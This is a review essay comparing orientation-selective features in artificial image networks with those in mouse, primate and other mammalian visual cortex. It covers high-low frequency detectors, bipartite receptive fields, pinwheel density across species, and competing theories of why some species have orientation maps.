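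When the statistics have their effect also matters. Olshausen and Field's program learned from photographs, but *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024) reports that the arrangement of preferred orientations across the mouse retina develops without visual experience and does not depend on retinal waves, the bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. If image statistics explain this arrangement, they must have acted through natural selection rather than individual learning.

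### High-low frequency detectors in artificial networks

Edge detectors are a somewhat weak test of universality because researchers expected them. High-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets coarse, are more informative. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues (2021) describe 15 of them in a single early layer of InceptionV1 and say they would not have predicted them.

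They first generated images from random noise, changing the pixels step by step to increase a unit's response. The images always had fine detail on one side and little on the other, even when the procedure rewarded variety. The photographs that activated the units most strongly often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the units also responded to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, where no object ends, so they don't only detect object boundaries. Finally, the team made artificial images with a different frequency on each side and rotated them. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the 15 units covered the full circle.

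The weights show how the network builds them. The units in the preceding layers that matter most fall into two groups, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse texture, both largely regardless of orientation. All the high-low detectors use the same two groups and differ only in the spatial arrangement. If $H(p)$ and $L(p)$ are the amounts of fine and coarse texture at position $p$, a detector for angle $\theta$ computes approximately

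$$r_\theta = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_p s_\theta(p)\,[H(p)-L(p)] - b\Big)$$

where $s_\theta(p)$ is positive on one side of a line at angle $\theta$ and negative on the other, and $b$ is a threshold. Fine texture excites the unit on the first side and inhibits it on the second, and coarse texture does the reverse.

The next layer uses the high-low detectors' output mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight take part in some kind of boundary detection. Many of the eight don't distinguish between the two directions of the change. A detector for vertical boundaries, for instance, receives excitation whether the fine texture is on the left or the right.

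Schubert and colleagues then found counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each counterpart was an individual unit rather than a mixture of units fitted afterwards, and each network had a family of them covering all angles. They appeared 29% to 33% of the way through the network, counting by layer number. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and another Inception model, the weights again separated into a fine and a coarse component, arranged on opposite sides. The match is very close, since the feature, the circuit and the stage are all similar across networks.

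However, the networks had all learned from ImageNet, and photographers often blur the background. This blur comes from camera lenses, and a network could learn to exploit it without learning much about the world. In an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the team found only some candidates, for three of the directions. That is mild evidence that the feature can still appear when the photographs change, but these photographs also came from cameras, so the feature could still depend on lens blur.

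### A two-part receptive field in the mouse

Laboratory mice have presumably seen few photographs with blurred backgrounds before an experiment, so finding the same feature in them would be harder to attribute to cameras. The best candidates so far are the neurons with two-part receptive fields that Ding and colleagues found in mouse V1. The result depends on how well their networks predict real neurons, because the team used the networks to design the images that the mice saw on the second day. The predictions included corrections for eye movements, pupil size and running. On new images, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after allowing for noise, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.

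For each neuron, the team first used the networks to find the image $x^*$ that should excite it most. If $f(x)$ is the predicted response to image $x$, the search for 20 varied images then amounts to

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_{20}}\ \sum_{i<j}\|x_i-x_j\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i)\ge 0.85\,f(x^*)$$

The differences among the 20 images then indicate what the neuron ignores. Ding and colleagues chose 85% because a standard model of a complex cell keeps at least that much of its response as the stripes shift. They tested the procedure on simulated cells with known properties. It produced 20 nearly identical Gabor patches for a simple cell and Gabor patches with stripes in different positions for a complex cell.

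Real neurons covered a continuous range between these extremes. The team tested the two-part description using images with one fixed part and one part filled with random crops of a texture. These images drove the neurons at 86% of the level of the original 20 images, compared with only 31% for images made entirely of texture crops.

Removing the fixed part from a neuron's best image lowered the response to 74%, and removing the texture part lowered it to 33%, so both parts contributed. Closeness to the best image wasn't enough to explain the strong responses to the 20 images, because images that differed from it in random directions produced only 55% as much response, even though they were closer to it than any of the 20.

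The link to boundaries comes from a further experiment that used only the predictive networks. The team took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and filled the bird and the background with different gratings. Of 1,200 modelled neurons, 99.1% responded most to an image containing a boundary. At the preferred boundary, only spatial frequency changed for 39.2% of the neurons, only orientation for 21.6%, and both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single uniform grating.

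The detectors in InceptionV1 and the mouse are similar in that both divide the receptive field into a finer and a coarser part and respond to boundaries between textures. But in InceptionV1 either side responds to almost any pattern of the right fineness, while the coarse part of the mouse neuron needs a particular pattern. When Ding and colleagues replaced this fixed part with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55%. Spatial frequency also had only a weak influence in natural images, where its median correlation with predicted response was 0.09 in the texture part and −0.14 in the fixed part. A pure high-low frequency detector should not respond to a boundary where only the orientation changes, yet about a fifth of the mouse neurons responded most strongly to such a boundary.

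The features also differ in how common they are. The 15 units make up about 6% of their layer in InceptionV1, while most of the mouse neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part. I would call the mouse neurons relatives of the high-low frequency detectors, because they seem to do a similar job with a less specific frequency preference.

There is little evidence yet about whether the circuits match. Ding and colleagues also analysed a mouse in which other researchers had recorded neural activity and mapped connections with an electron microscope. Neurons receiving input through a synapse tolerated more variation in their preferred images than the neurons sending it. On an index where a simulated simple cell scores 0 and a complex cell 1, the increase averaged 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that came close without connecting. This fits the idea that tolerant cells collect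 input from less tolerant ones, but the difference is small and is based on 19 sending neurons. The result does not show separate groups of fine and coarse texture cells like those in InceptionV1.

The researchers seem to have become more cautious. The abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, suggests that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems." The published paper omits this from its abstract and says only, in its discussion, that the feature may be common to both. This caution seems right to me, because the researchers compared descriptions of the two systems rather than measuring both on the same images.

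### How mouse edge detectors differ from those of primates

Mice and macaques both have orientation-selective cells in V1, but the cells differ. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues (2024) showed mice small patches of moving stripes at different places within a single receptive field. A Gabor filter has one orientation throughout, so a neuron that acted like one would prefer the same angle everywhere. In some mouse neurons, the preferred angle varied by up to 90 degrees. The variation was larger in cells whose receptive fields were less Gabor-like, and it appeared in several cortical layers and with two recording methods. The images that a network model predicted would best excite macaque neurons were mostly Gabor-like. The macaque result therefore relies on a model, although it agrees with decades of direct recordings.

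Fu and colleagues suggest that mice extract complex features at an earlier stage than primates do, which may be faster but less general. This is plausible because mice have fewer stages of visual processing, but the recordings don't test whether the irregular receptive fields are useful.

A second difference is that a neuron's preferred orientation mostly stays the same in cats and primates when the stripes become wider or narrower, but shifts in mice. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste, 2016) reports recordings from five mice, in which the average shift was 22.9 degrees for stripes wider than the neuron's preferred width and 18.5 degrees for narrower ones.

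Their explanation keeps the Gabor filter but tilts it. The filter's fading envelope is normally longer along the stripes than across them. They rotated the envelope by 30 degrees and left the stripes alone. To see why this matters, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the envelope, with $x$ running across the stripes and $y$ along them. If the spatial frequency differs from the best one by a small fraction $\delta$, the preferred orientation shifts by approximately

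$$\alpha \approx -\frac{\Sigma_{xy}}{\Sigma_{yy}}\,\delta$$

radians. Without a tilt, $\Sigma_{xy}$ is zero and nothing shifts. With a tilt, coarser and finer stripes shift the preference in opposite directions. For an envelope twice as long as it is wide and tilted by 30 degrees, an exact calculation gives a shift of about 17 degrees when the frequency halves, which is in the right range.

Pattadkal and colleagues started from the wiring instead. In their model, a V1 neuron receives input from randomly chosen thalamic cells that respond to roughly the same part of the scene. Some are ON cells, which respond to light, and others are OFF cells, which respond to dark. None is selective for orientation. But a random scatter of ON and OFF inputs is never perfectly even, so some orientations drive the neuron more strongly than others.

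A simplified version shows where the shifts come from. Give each input a position $x_j$ and a sign $s_j$, which is $+1$ for ON and $-1$ for OFF. For moving stripes with wave vector $k$, which points across the stripes and has length $2\pi$ times the spatial frequency, the total input rises and falls with an amplitude proportional to

$$A(k) = \Big|\sum_j s_j\,e^{i k\cdot x_j}\Big|$$

Rotating the stripes moves $k$ around a circle, and the preferred orientation is wherever $A$ is largest on that circle. Changing the stripe width changes the circle's radius, and the peak may then be at a different orientation. If the positions scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, the sums for two wave vectors have a correlation of $e^{-\sigma^2|k-k'|^2/2}$. With the model's scatter of 7 degrees of visual angle, the correlation for stripes at the same orientation is 0.91 between 0.03 and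 0.04 cycles per degree, and 0.42 between 0.01 and 0.04. Preferred orientations should therefore be similar at nearby frequencies and differ more as the frequencies get further apart.

With random wiring, a cell's tuning weakens as it collects more inputs, because the steady part of their total grows in proportion to their number, while the part that varies with orientation grows only with the square root. Pattadkal and colleagues avoided this by making excitation and inhibition in their model cortex both strong and nearly equal, so that the steady part largely cancels. The tuning survived when they raised the number of inputs from 25 to 100.

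They tested the prediction with electrical recordings from 38 mouse neurons and imaging of 606. When the frequency fell from 0.04 to 0.02 cycles per degree, the average shift was 29.8 degrees in the model, 30.2 in the electrical recordings and 22.2 in the imaging. They also correlated the preferences at 0.04 with those at 0.03 and at 0.01. The correlation was lower at 0.01 than at 0.03, by 0.71 in the model but only 0.46 in the mice. About half of that difference disappeared when they limited the model to as little data as the experiment provided.

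The model's thalamus is simpler than a real one. In awake mice, around half of the thalamic inputs to layer 4 carry some information about orientation. Adding elongated thalamic receptive fields to the model raised its neurons' average selectivity from 0.23 to 0.32 on a standard index but didn't remove the shifts. The model also leaves out the real cortex's tendency to have some preferential connections between cells with similar tuning, which could explain why the shifts are smaller in mice.

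The tilted Gabor and the random wiring can both produce the average shift, but Fu and colleagues' patches help distinguish them. A tilted Gabor has the same stripes everywhere, so it is hard to see how its preferred angle could vary by 90 degrees between parts of the receptive field. An uneven scatter of inputs could easily produce that variation. Pattadkal and colleagues also found that some neurons had large shifts and others had none, as one would expect if chance plays a large part.

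The wiring can also be partly ordered. In *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex*, Tring, Duan and Ringach (2022) found that mouse V1 has patches dominated by ON or OFF responses. They could explain the variety of nearby receptive fields by assuming that each neuron adds up a few of the signals available in its neighbourhood. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* (2022) models mouse receptive fields as random draws with a typical size and spatial frequency. In both accounts the inputs have some order, but neither requires each cell's inputs to be arranged in a row.

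### What input statistics leave open

Random wiring weakens one common argument for efficient coding. If a cell can become orientation-selective just by sampling its inputs unevenly, then finding such cells in another animal is weak evidence that its visual system has adapted to natural images. The shape of the receptive fields is better evidence, because the regular, Gabor-like fields of macaques resemble those that Olshausen and Field's program learned from photographs, and a random scatter of inputs would seldom produce them.

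Natural scenes also don't explain why mice and macaques differ. The two animals arguably receive different input, since mice have much blurrier vision, live near the ground and look for different things. This may explain why mice prefer coarser stripes. It is less clear why blur would make the preferred angle change within a receptive field, and a difference in wiring seems to me a more likely cause.

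The sparse-coding objective does not predict whether the retina, the thalamus or the cortex should detect orientation. It also contains no distances between units, so it does not predict whether neighbouring cells will prefer similar angles or unrelated ones.

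## Orientation maps across mammals: pinwheels and salt-and-pepper

Pinwheels occur in cats, ferrets, tree shrews and every primate that researchers have examined, while the salt-and-pepper layout occurs in mice, other rodents and rabbits. In animals with pinwheels, cells that lie above one another prefer nearly the same orientation. Researchers call such a stack an orientation column and the pattern across the surface an orientation map. Both groups have retinotopy, meaning that neighbouring points in the scene project to neighbouring points in V1, but they differ in the arrangement of cells that respond to the same part of the scene.

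### Three ways to record a layout

The oldest method is to push a fine electrode through the cortex and measure the preferred orientation of each cell it records. A track parallel to the surface shows whether preferred orientation shifts gradually, and a perpendicular track shows whether cells stacked above one another share the same preference. Each track samples only a thin line of tissue, so a few tracks can easily miss a pattern, particularly one finer than the distance between recording sites.

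Intrinsic signal imaging covers several millimetres at once. Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022), in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, used it on the tammar wallaby, a small kangaroo. They shone green light on the exposed cortex and filmed it while the animal saw moving stripes. Active regions fill with blood and look darker. If $R_k(x)$ is the response at point $x$ to stripes at angle $\theta_k$, a standard way to turn such images into a map is to compute

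$$z(x) = \sum_k R_k(x)\,e^{2i\theta_k}$$

The preferred orientation at $x$ is half the angle of the complex number $z(x)$. A pinwheel centre is a point where $z(x)=0$, so no orientation is preferred there.

Each pixel combines signals from many cells. If those cells' preferred orientations are thoroughly mixed, every orientation produces about the same signal and the image shows no map. But a blank image can also come from clusters too small for the camera to resolve, or from a poor recording. The method can produce false maps too, because researchers usually filter the images to remove very broad and very fine variations, and random noise filtered this way contains pinwheels. A convincing map therefore needs a second check. Jung and colleagues compared their map with electrode recordings from 49 cells and found a median difference in preferred orientation of 8 degrees, whereas unrelated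 orientations would give 45.

Two-photon calcium imaging resolves single cells. The neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they fire, and a laser scans them one thin plane at a time. This is the best method for telling whether immediate neighbours respond best to similar orientations, but it normally covers a small area near the surface. It can therefore miss a pattern that repeats over a distance longer than the microscope's field of view, which intrinsic imaging detects well.

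### Counting pinwheels

Maps differ in scale, so researchers first measure the column spacing $\Lambda$, the typical distance between neighbouring regions that prefer the same orientation. A patch with area $\Lambda^2$, one hypercolumn, normally contains all orientations. If a region of area $A$ contains $N$ pinwheels, its pinwheel density is

$$\rho = \frac{N}{A}\,\Lambda^2$$

A map's $\rho$ depends on its pattern but not its scale. Parallel bands of orientation have no pinwheels, so $\rho=0$. In the regular map $z(x,y)=\cos(2\pi x/\Lambda)+i\cos(2\pi y/\Lambda)$, pinwheels lie where both cosines vanish, at points spaced $\Lambda/2$ apart in each direction, so $\rho=4$.

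Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues (2010), in *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex*, compared ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates also called bush babies). The three lineages separated more than 65 million years ago, yet their pinwheel densities were almost identical and close to $\pi$, or about 3.14. Several other statistics of the pinwheel arrangement also agreed. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* reports that the species' maps differ in geometry by at most a few percent, and that later measurements in cats came very close to the same density. Researchers call this shared arrangement the common design.

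The appearance of $\pi$ is less mysterious than it looks. Suppose a map is a random sum of waves that run in all directions and all have wavelength $\Lambda$, so that their wave number is $k=2\pi/\Lambda$. The expected number of zeros per unit area in such a sum is $k^2/4\pi$, and so

$$\rho = \frac{(2\pi/\Lambda)^2}{4\pi}\,\Lambda^2 = \pi$$

If the wave numbers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20%, the density rises by 4%, to 3.27. A disorderly map with fairly constant spacing should therefore have a density near $\pi$. Such a density rules out a regular grid like the one above, but it doesn't identify the process that built the map. The agreement on the other statistics is probably more informative.

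Meng, Tanaka and Poon (2012) disputed this interpretation in a comment on the 2010 paper. According to the reply by Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012), Meng and colleagues conjectured that pinwheel density scales with body and brain size. If it did, agreement among three fairly small animals would be weak evidence for a universal design. Keil and colleagues answered that their data covered a 40-fold range of body sizes and did not support the conjecture. They accepted that size may constrain how visual cortex evolves, but not that it determines the outcome, because rodents and rabbits of all sizes seem to lack orientation maps.

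### A tiny primate and a large rodent

The mouse lemur, a primate that weighs about 60 grams, allowed a stronger test. Ho, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Orientation Preference Maps in Microcebus murinus Reveal Size-Invariant Design Principles*, imaged its V1 through a window in the skull and found pinwheels that stayed in place over two weeks of repeated imaging. The average density was 3.16 (95% confidence interval 2.85 to 3.38), compared with 3.24 (2.85 to 3.67) in macaques, which weigh more than a hundred times as much. The data therefore exclude a steep dependence on size but not a mild one.

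The lemur's pinwheels were also about as far apart as the macaque's, with an average distance to the nearest neighbour of 0.357 column spacings in the lemur and 0.349 in the macaque. Points scattered independently at a density of $\pi$ would be only $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})\approx0.28$ spacings from their nearest neighbour on average, so the pinwheels in both species are more evenly spread than randomly placed points.

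Column spacing was only slightly smaller in the lemur (0.54 mm) than in the macaque (0.70 mm). The lemur has room for its columns partly because V1 takes up about 21% of its cortical surface, compared with 10% in macaques and 3% in humans. Even so, it has only about 550 pinwheels per hemisphere, compared with an estimate of nearly 8,000 based on the macaque figures.

Ho and colleagues found no sign of ocular dominance columns, the alternating patches in macaque V1 that favour one eye or the other. They caution that intrinsic imaging may not be sensitive enough to detect them. The same caution applies to any species in which a map has been sought only with this method and not found.

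The evidence that rodents lack orientation maps, though, now comes from more than one method and includes a species with good eyesight. The gray squirrel is active by day and relies heavily on vision, and Jung and colleagues describe its V1 as similar to the ferret's in all obvious respects. Neuroscientists who examined it with intrinsic imaging and electrodes found cells well tuned to orientation but no map, and their vertical electrode tracks gave little evidence of columns.

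The agouti, a large South American rodent, is an even better test because its V1 covers 320 mm², more than six times the area of the mouse lemur's. It is also active by day, and Schmidt and Wolf report that its cells are only slightly less selective for orientation than a cat's. Ferreiro, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial clustering of orientation preference in primary visual cortex*, found no periodic map in agouti V1. Unlike in the squirrel, cells along a vertical track tended to have similar preferences. But many agouti cells preferred horizontal edges, which could explain some of this similarity even without columns.

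### Pinwheels in a marsupial

The wallaby matters because its ancestors separated from those of placental mammals about 160 million years ago. Jung and colleagues found pinwheels in all six wallabies they imaged. Roughly three quarters of the 195 single cells they recorded were orientation-selective, whereas earlier studies of an American opossum and an Australian possum had reported fewer than half. The difference could be real or a result of the older method of recording one cell at a time.

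Wallaby maps differ a little from those of cats and primates. The region for central vision has ordinary-looking pinwheels, but in the region for peripheral vision, horizontal and vertical preferences form alternating bands with pinwheels at their edges. The average pinwheel density was 2.81 in two central maps and 2.53 in four peripheral ones, or 2.62 over all six. That overall average is about three standard errors below $\pi$, based on the variation between animals. This is not conclusive with so few animals, but we would expect a lower density in a map with more bands. Brain size is unlikely to explain the low density, since a wallaby's brain is about as large as a cat's and the cat's density is 3.09. The wallaby is therefore stronger evidence that pinwheels are widespread than that their density is a universal constant.

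Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, give areas for two more species, the tree shrew and the rabbit. Together with the other recordings, they show how poorly the size of V1 predicts its layout:

| Species | Lineage | Layout | V1 area | Pinwheel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse lemur | Primates | Pinwheels | 49 mm² | 3.16 |
| Tree shrew | Tree shrews | Pinwheels | 60 mm² | Close to $\pi$ |
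| Gray squirrel | Rodents | Salt-and-pepper | Larger than the mouse lemur's | – |
| Rabbit | Rabbits and hares | Salt-and-pepper | 80 mm² | – |
| Agouti | Rodents | Salt-and-pepper | 320 mm² | – |
| Cat | Carnivores | Pinwheels | Similar to the agouti's | 3.09 |
| Macaque | Primates | Pinwheels | 1,181 mm² | 3.24 |
| Tammar wallaby | Marsupials | Pinwheels | – | 2.62 |

Birds also seem to have both layouts. Their nearest counterpart to V1 is the visual wulst, a bulge on top of the forebrain that receives visual signals from the thalamus. Schmidt and Wolf cite reports of a periodic map in the barn owl's wulst and an interspersed layout in the pigeon's, even though pigeons see quite sharply. *Multiple Visual Field Representations in the Visual Wulst* adds that researchers have not found pinwheels in chicks. The paper itself studies the zebra finch, whose wulst contains at least three separate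 maps of the visual field. Cells in one map tended to prefer upward motion, while those in another preferred downward motion. These results don't settle which layout the finch has, because the experimenters moved bars in only four directions and could not separate a cell's preferred orientation from its preferred direction.

### Is the mouse layout really random?

In a strict salt-and-pepper layout, nearby cells would have preferences no more similar than those of distant cells. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, tested this with two-photon imaging in awake mice. They flashed stripes at random orientations and widths, four patterns a second for 20 minutes, and estimated how strongly each cell responded to every combination. They then correlated these response profiles between pairs of cells in the same field of view.

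Nearby cells were more alike. The similarity $s$ fell with the distance $d$ between two cells approximately as

$$s(d) = s_\infty + C\,e^{-d/\ell}, \qquad \ell \approx 38\ \mu\text{m}$$

where $C$ is the extra similarity of cells at the same spot and $s_\infty$ is the similarity of distant cells. The latter is above zero because most mouse cells respond fairly well to wide stripes. At 100 μm, only about 7% of the extra similarity remains. The trend was statistically significant in 42 of 74 experiments taken one at a time. It also held when the team compared preferred orientations alone, and it extended up to 120 μm in depth, as short vertical columns would produce.

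Some kinds of contamination could have produced the same clustering. Inhibitory neurons pool signals from the cells around them, so including them would make neighbours look alike. The team removed all cells whose signals looked inhibitory, and the clustering remained. A branch of one neuron might also be mistaken for a second neuron with identical tuning, so the team excluded the smallest 20% of the outlined cells, and the clustering again remained.

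Ringach and colleagues reanalysed an influential two-photon study of rats that had found no relationship between distance and preferred direction. Among pairs of neurons up to 100 μm apart, the correlation between distance and difference in preference was 0.22 and significant. It dropped to 0.07 when they included pairs up to 250 μm apart, because the many distant pairs hid the trend. Even within 100 μm, distance accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

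Ringach and colleagues conclude that mouse V1 is not strictly salt-and-pepper and resembles a degraded version of the arrangement in cats and monkeys. Ho and colleagues argue against treating the mouse clusters as shrunken primate columns. Their curve fitted to primate column spacing implies a spacing of about 0.55 mm for a 25-gram animal, roughly ten times the size of the mouse clusters, though that extrapolation relies on very few species. More importantly, nobody has shown that the mouse clusters repeat at regular intervals, as primate columns do. Ringach and colleagues saw no evidence that they do, but their fields of view were small.

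A recent review, *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, keeps the distinction between the two layouts but describes similarity between neighbours as a principle common to all the species. The principle is true, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes the cat layout from the mouse layout, because a cell's preferred orientation predicts its neighbour's well in a cat and poorly in a mouse. "Salt-and-pepper" is still a fair name for the mouse layout as long as it doesn't imply perfect randomness.

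### Which layout came first

Rodents and rabbits form a group called Glires. Their closest relatives in this comparison are the primates and tree shrews, followed by the group that includes carnivores and hoofed mammals, and then the marsupials. If the common ancestor of all these animals had pinwheels, a single loss at the base of Glires explains the present pattern. If the ancestor had a salt-and-pepper layout, at least three changes are needed, for example separate gains of pinwheels in marsupials, in the carnivore group, and in the group of primates and tree shrews. Before the wallaby recordings, a salt-and-pepper ancestor required two changes and a pinwheel ancestor required one.

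Jung and colleagues favour pinwheels as the ancestral layout on these grounds. They also mention that Glires evolved relatively recently, but this adds little because Glires and the primate group arose from the same split and are therefore equally old.

Counting changes works well only if gains and losses are about equally likely. Suppose the ancestor had no pinwheels and each of the four lineages had an even chance of gaining them. The chance that exactly the three observed lineages gained them is $0.5^4\approx0.06$. Now suppose the ancestor had pinwheels and each lineage had a 5% chance of losing them. The chance that only Glires lost them is $0.05\times0.95^3\approx0.04$. With a 10% chance of loss, it is 0.07. These probabilities are invented, but they show that we can't infer from the count whether the ancestor had pinwheels unless we know how easily pinwheels evolve.

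Pinwheels probably evolved separately in barn owls and mammals. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor over 300 million years ago, and other birds apparently lack pinwheels.

The main argument for an ancestral salt-and-pepper layout is that early mammals had small brains. Ho and colleagues report that V1 covers 2 mm² in the tenrec, a small insect-eating mammal, and say it was smaller still in early relatives of the placental mammals. At the mouse lemur's column spacing, 2 mm² would hold about seven hypercolumns, which might leave gaps in what the animal could detect at each point in the scene. *Coverage, Continuity and Visual Cortical Architecture* (2011) notes that no living mammal with such a small visual cortex is known to have orientation columns. This evidence is limited because researchers have mapped few very small mammals outside the rodents. Column spacing also varies more with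 size in carnivores than in primates, so an early mammal could have had narrower columns than a lemur.

Differences in circuitry also give some support to independent origins. According to Ho and colleagues, orientation selectivity first appears in layer 4 of V1 in several non-primates but only after layer 4 in primates. They think this difference, together with the different scaling of column spacing, suggests that carnivores and primates evolved columns separately. However, the two groups may have inherited columns and later changed how they compute orientation. Schmidt and Wolf also consider an ancestral salt-and-pepper layout plausible. They point to recently evolved genes that are active in the developing brains of primates and may have helped to expand the cortex, but genes specific to primates can't explain why cats and wallabies also have pinwheels.

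Jung and colleagues also suggest a compromise, in which all mammals inherited the genetic means to build pinwheels but only some lineages use them. The mechanism would then be homologous even if the maps evolved several times. The weak clustering in mice would fit this idea, but it could equally be a remnant of a lost map. Nobody has yet identified the genes involved.

Current evidence does not clearly favor either interpretation. The species without maps all belong to Glires, so the many rodent recordings amount to little more than one data point about ancestry. Outside Glires, primates and tree shrews, Jung and colleagues could include only three placental mammals, the cat, the ferret and the sheep, all of which have fairly large brains. Recordings from a tenrec or a small opossum would be more useful than recordings from another rodent. Finding pinwheels in such an animal would seriously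 weaken the brain-size argument. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because its ancestors might have had pinwheels and the lineage lost them as its brain shrank.

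## What decides which layout a species has

Most explanations of the two layouts pick one quantity, such as the number of neurons in V1, and propose that species above some threshold develop orientation maps and species below it do not. We can test such a theory without knowing the threshold. If a species without a map scores clearly higher than a species with one, no threshold can classify both correctly. The agouti, a rodent, has a far larger V1 than the mouse lemur, but only the mouse lemur has a map. This rules out the simplest theory, that a large V1 is enough to produce a map.

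### Wiring length and the number of neurons

Axons take up space and use energy, so a cortex saves both if connected cells sit close together. In cats, tree shrews and macaques, V1 cells connect preferentially to cells with similar orientation preferences. Placing connected cells together therefore groups similar preferences, and models built on this principle produce pinwheels. If the connections ignore orientation, the same principle gives a salt-and-pepper layout. But this does not explain the salt-and-pepper layout of rodents, whose V1 cells also favour partners with similar preferences, as Weigand and Cuntz (2020) point out in *A simple model for detailed visual cortex maps predicts fixed hypercolumn sizes*.

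Weigand and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the number of neurons determines the layout. Their program compares the connections of every pair of model neurons and places neurons with similar connections close together. Using the same rule for forming connections, it produced a pinwheel with many neurons and a seemingly disordered layout with few. According to the Max Planck Society's *Cell number determines structure of neural maps*, the group got this result from two radically different models.

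The likely reason is noise. Suppose connections form at random, with a higher probability between cells with similar preferences. Two similar cells will then share more partners than two dissimilar cells. This surplus grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while chance fluctuations in it grow only with the square root of that number. With 100 times as many neurons, the surplus is therefore ten times larger relative to the noise. The program only finds which arrangement would keep wiring short. It does not model how a brain grows, since real neurons don't shuffle around until their wiring is short.

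In the 2020 version of the model, species with maps have about 30,000 neurons per pinwheel, and a cortex with room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels should have a salt-and-pepper layout. The threshold is therefore about 9 million neurons. Ibbotson and Jung list nearly 6 million cells for rabbit V1, enough for about 200 pinwheels, and the rabbit has no map, as the model predicts. The ferret (7.6 million) and the tree shrew (8 million) have maps even though their counts are slightly below the threshold, but the figures are rough enough to allow for that difference.

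The agouti is stronger evidence against the idea that neuron number decides the layout. It has no map despite having 12 million cells, enough for 400 pinwheels, while the wallaby has a map with only 3.5 million, enough for fewer than 120. Even if the wallaby count is badly wrong, the agouti still has more cells than the ferret and the tree shrew, which also have maps. Neuron number might set a minimum for a map, but it can't explain why some species have maps and others don't.

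### The size of V1 relative to the retina

The retina's output neurons, ganglion cells, come in the same ON and OFF types as the thalamic cells they feed. Each type covers the retina in a fairly even mosaic. Ringach (2007), in *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex*, proposed that the layout of the orientation map originates in these mosaics. A V1 cell that receives input from one ON cell and a neighbouring OFF cell prefers edges at right angles to the line between them. V1 cells that receive input from the same pair therefore prefer the same orientation.

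Song, Jang and Paik (2019), in *Development of periodic and salt-and-pepper orientation maps from a common retinal origin*, used this idea to explain differences between species. In an animal with a large V1 and a small retina, many neighbouring V1 cells draw on the same few ganglion cells, and preferred orientation changes gradually. In an animal with a small V1 and a large retina, the next V1 cell already draws on a different part of the mosaic, where the ON and OFF cells happen to lie in some other direction. If $A_V$ and $A_R$ are the areas of V1 and the retina, two V1 cells a distance $s$ apart draw on retinal points that are, on average, about

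$$s_R = s\sqrt{\frac{A_R}{A_V}}$$

apart. The formula ignores the extra cortex that many animals devote to central vision, and the division of the scene between the two hemispheres, but it shows which way the effect should go.

In *Retino-Cortical Mapping Ratio Predicts Columnar and Salt-and-Pepper Organization*, Jang, Song and Paik (2020) could predict the layout of eight species from the ratio alone. Schmidt and Wolf later added the agouti and the mouse lemur. The agouti's V1 covers 320 mm² and its retina 500 mm², so its ratio is 0.64, compared with 0.6 in the tree shrew and 0.4 in the lemur. V1 cells 100 μm apart therefore correspond to retinal points 125 μm apart in the agouti, 129 μm in the tree shrew and 158 μm in the lemur. According to the theory, the agouti should have the smoothest map of the three, but it is the only one without a map.

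The agouti and the tree shrew are too close together for that comparison to be strong evidence. The agouti's V1 area also relies partly on unpublished measurements, but the area would have to be below 200 mm² to bring the agouti's ratio under the lemur's, and an error that large seems unlikely. Jung and colleagues added the wallaby and also concluded that the area ratio is a poor predictor. A 2026 review, *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, still describes the theory as successful across species, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

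A variant remains viable for now. Jung and colleagues divided the number of V1 neurons by the number of ganglion cells instead of comparing areas, and this ratio classified the wallaby correctly. They had no cell densities for the agouti or the mouse lemur, the two animals for which the original failed, so the variant has not yet been tested on them.

One version of the retinal blueprint idea relies on moiré interference, the large-scale pattern that appears when two fine, regular grids overlap. Ibbotson and Jung cite measurements and simulations suggesting that real retinal mosaics are too irregular to produce an orientation map this way.

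### How densely the thalamus samples the scene

Najafian, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain*, look instead at the fibres that carry visual signals from the thalamus to V1. They define sampling density as

$$V = I \times R$$

where $I$ is the number of fibres per degree of the visual field and $R$ is the width of their receptive fields in degrees. $V$ is therefore the number of fibres, counted along a line, whose receptive fields cover the same point.

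They illustrate the theory with a small and a large cortex, each covering eight positions in the scene. The small one receives 32 fibres, or four per position: an ON and an OFF fibre from each eye. With no spare fibres to group, it can only arrange them by position. The large one receives 512 fibres, or 64 per position, which it can sort into four clusters by eye and by ON or OFF. The fibres then branch out and overlap, so each spot in the cortex receives mostly one type, with some of the opposite type from a neighbouring cluster. The direction of the offset between the two types sets the spot's preferred orientation, and this direction changes gradually across the cortex because the clusters are wide.

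In simulations, the same retinal mosaic produced a map when its cells were close together but not when they were further apart. Even at high density, no map formed if the fibres were not sorted. The theory therefore requires both dense input and sorting, and a species could lack a map because either is missing.

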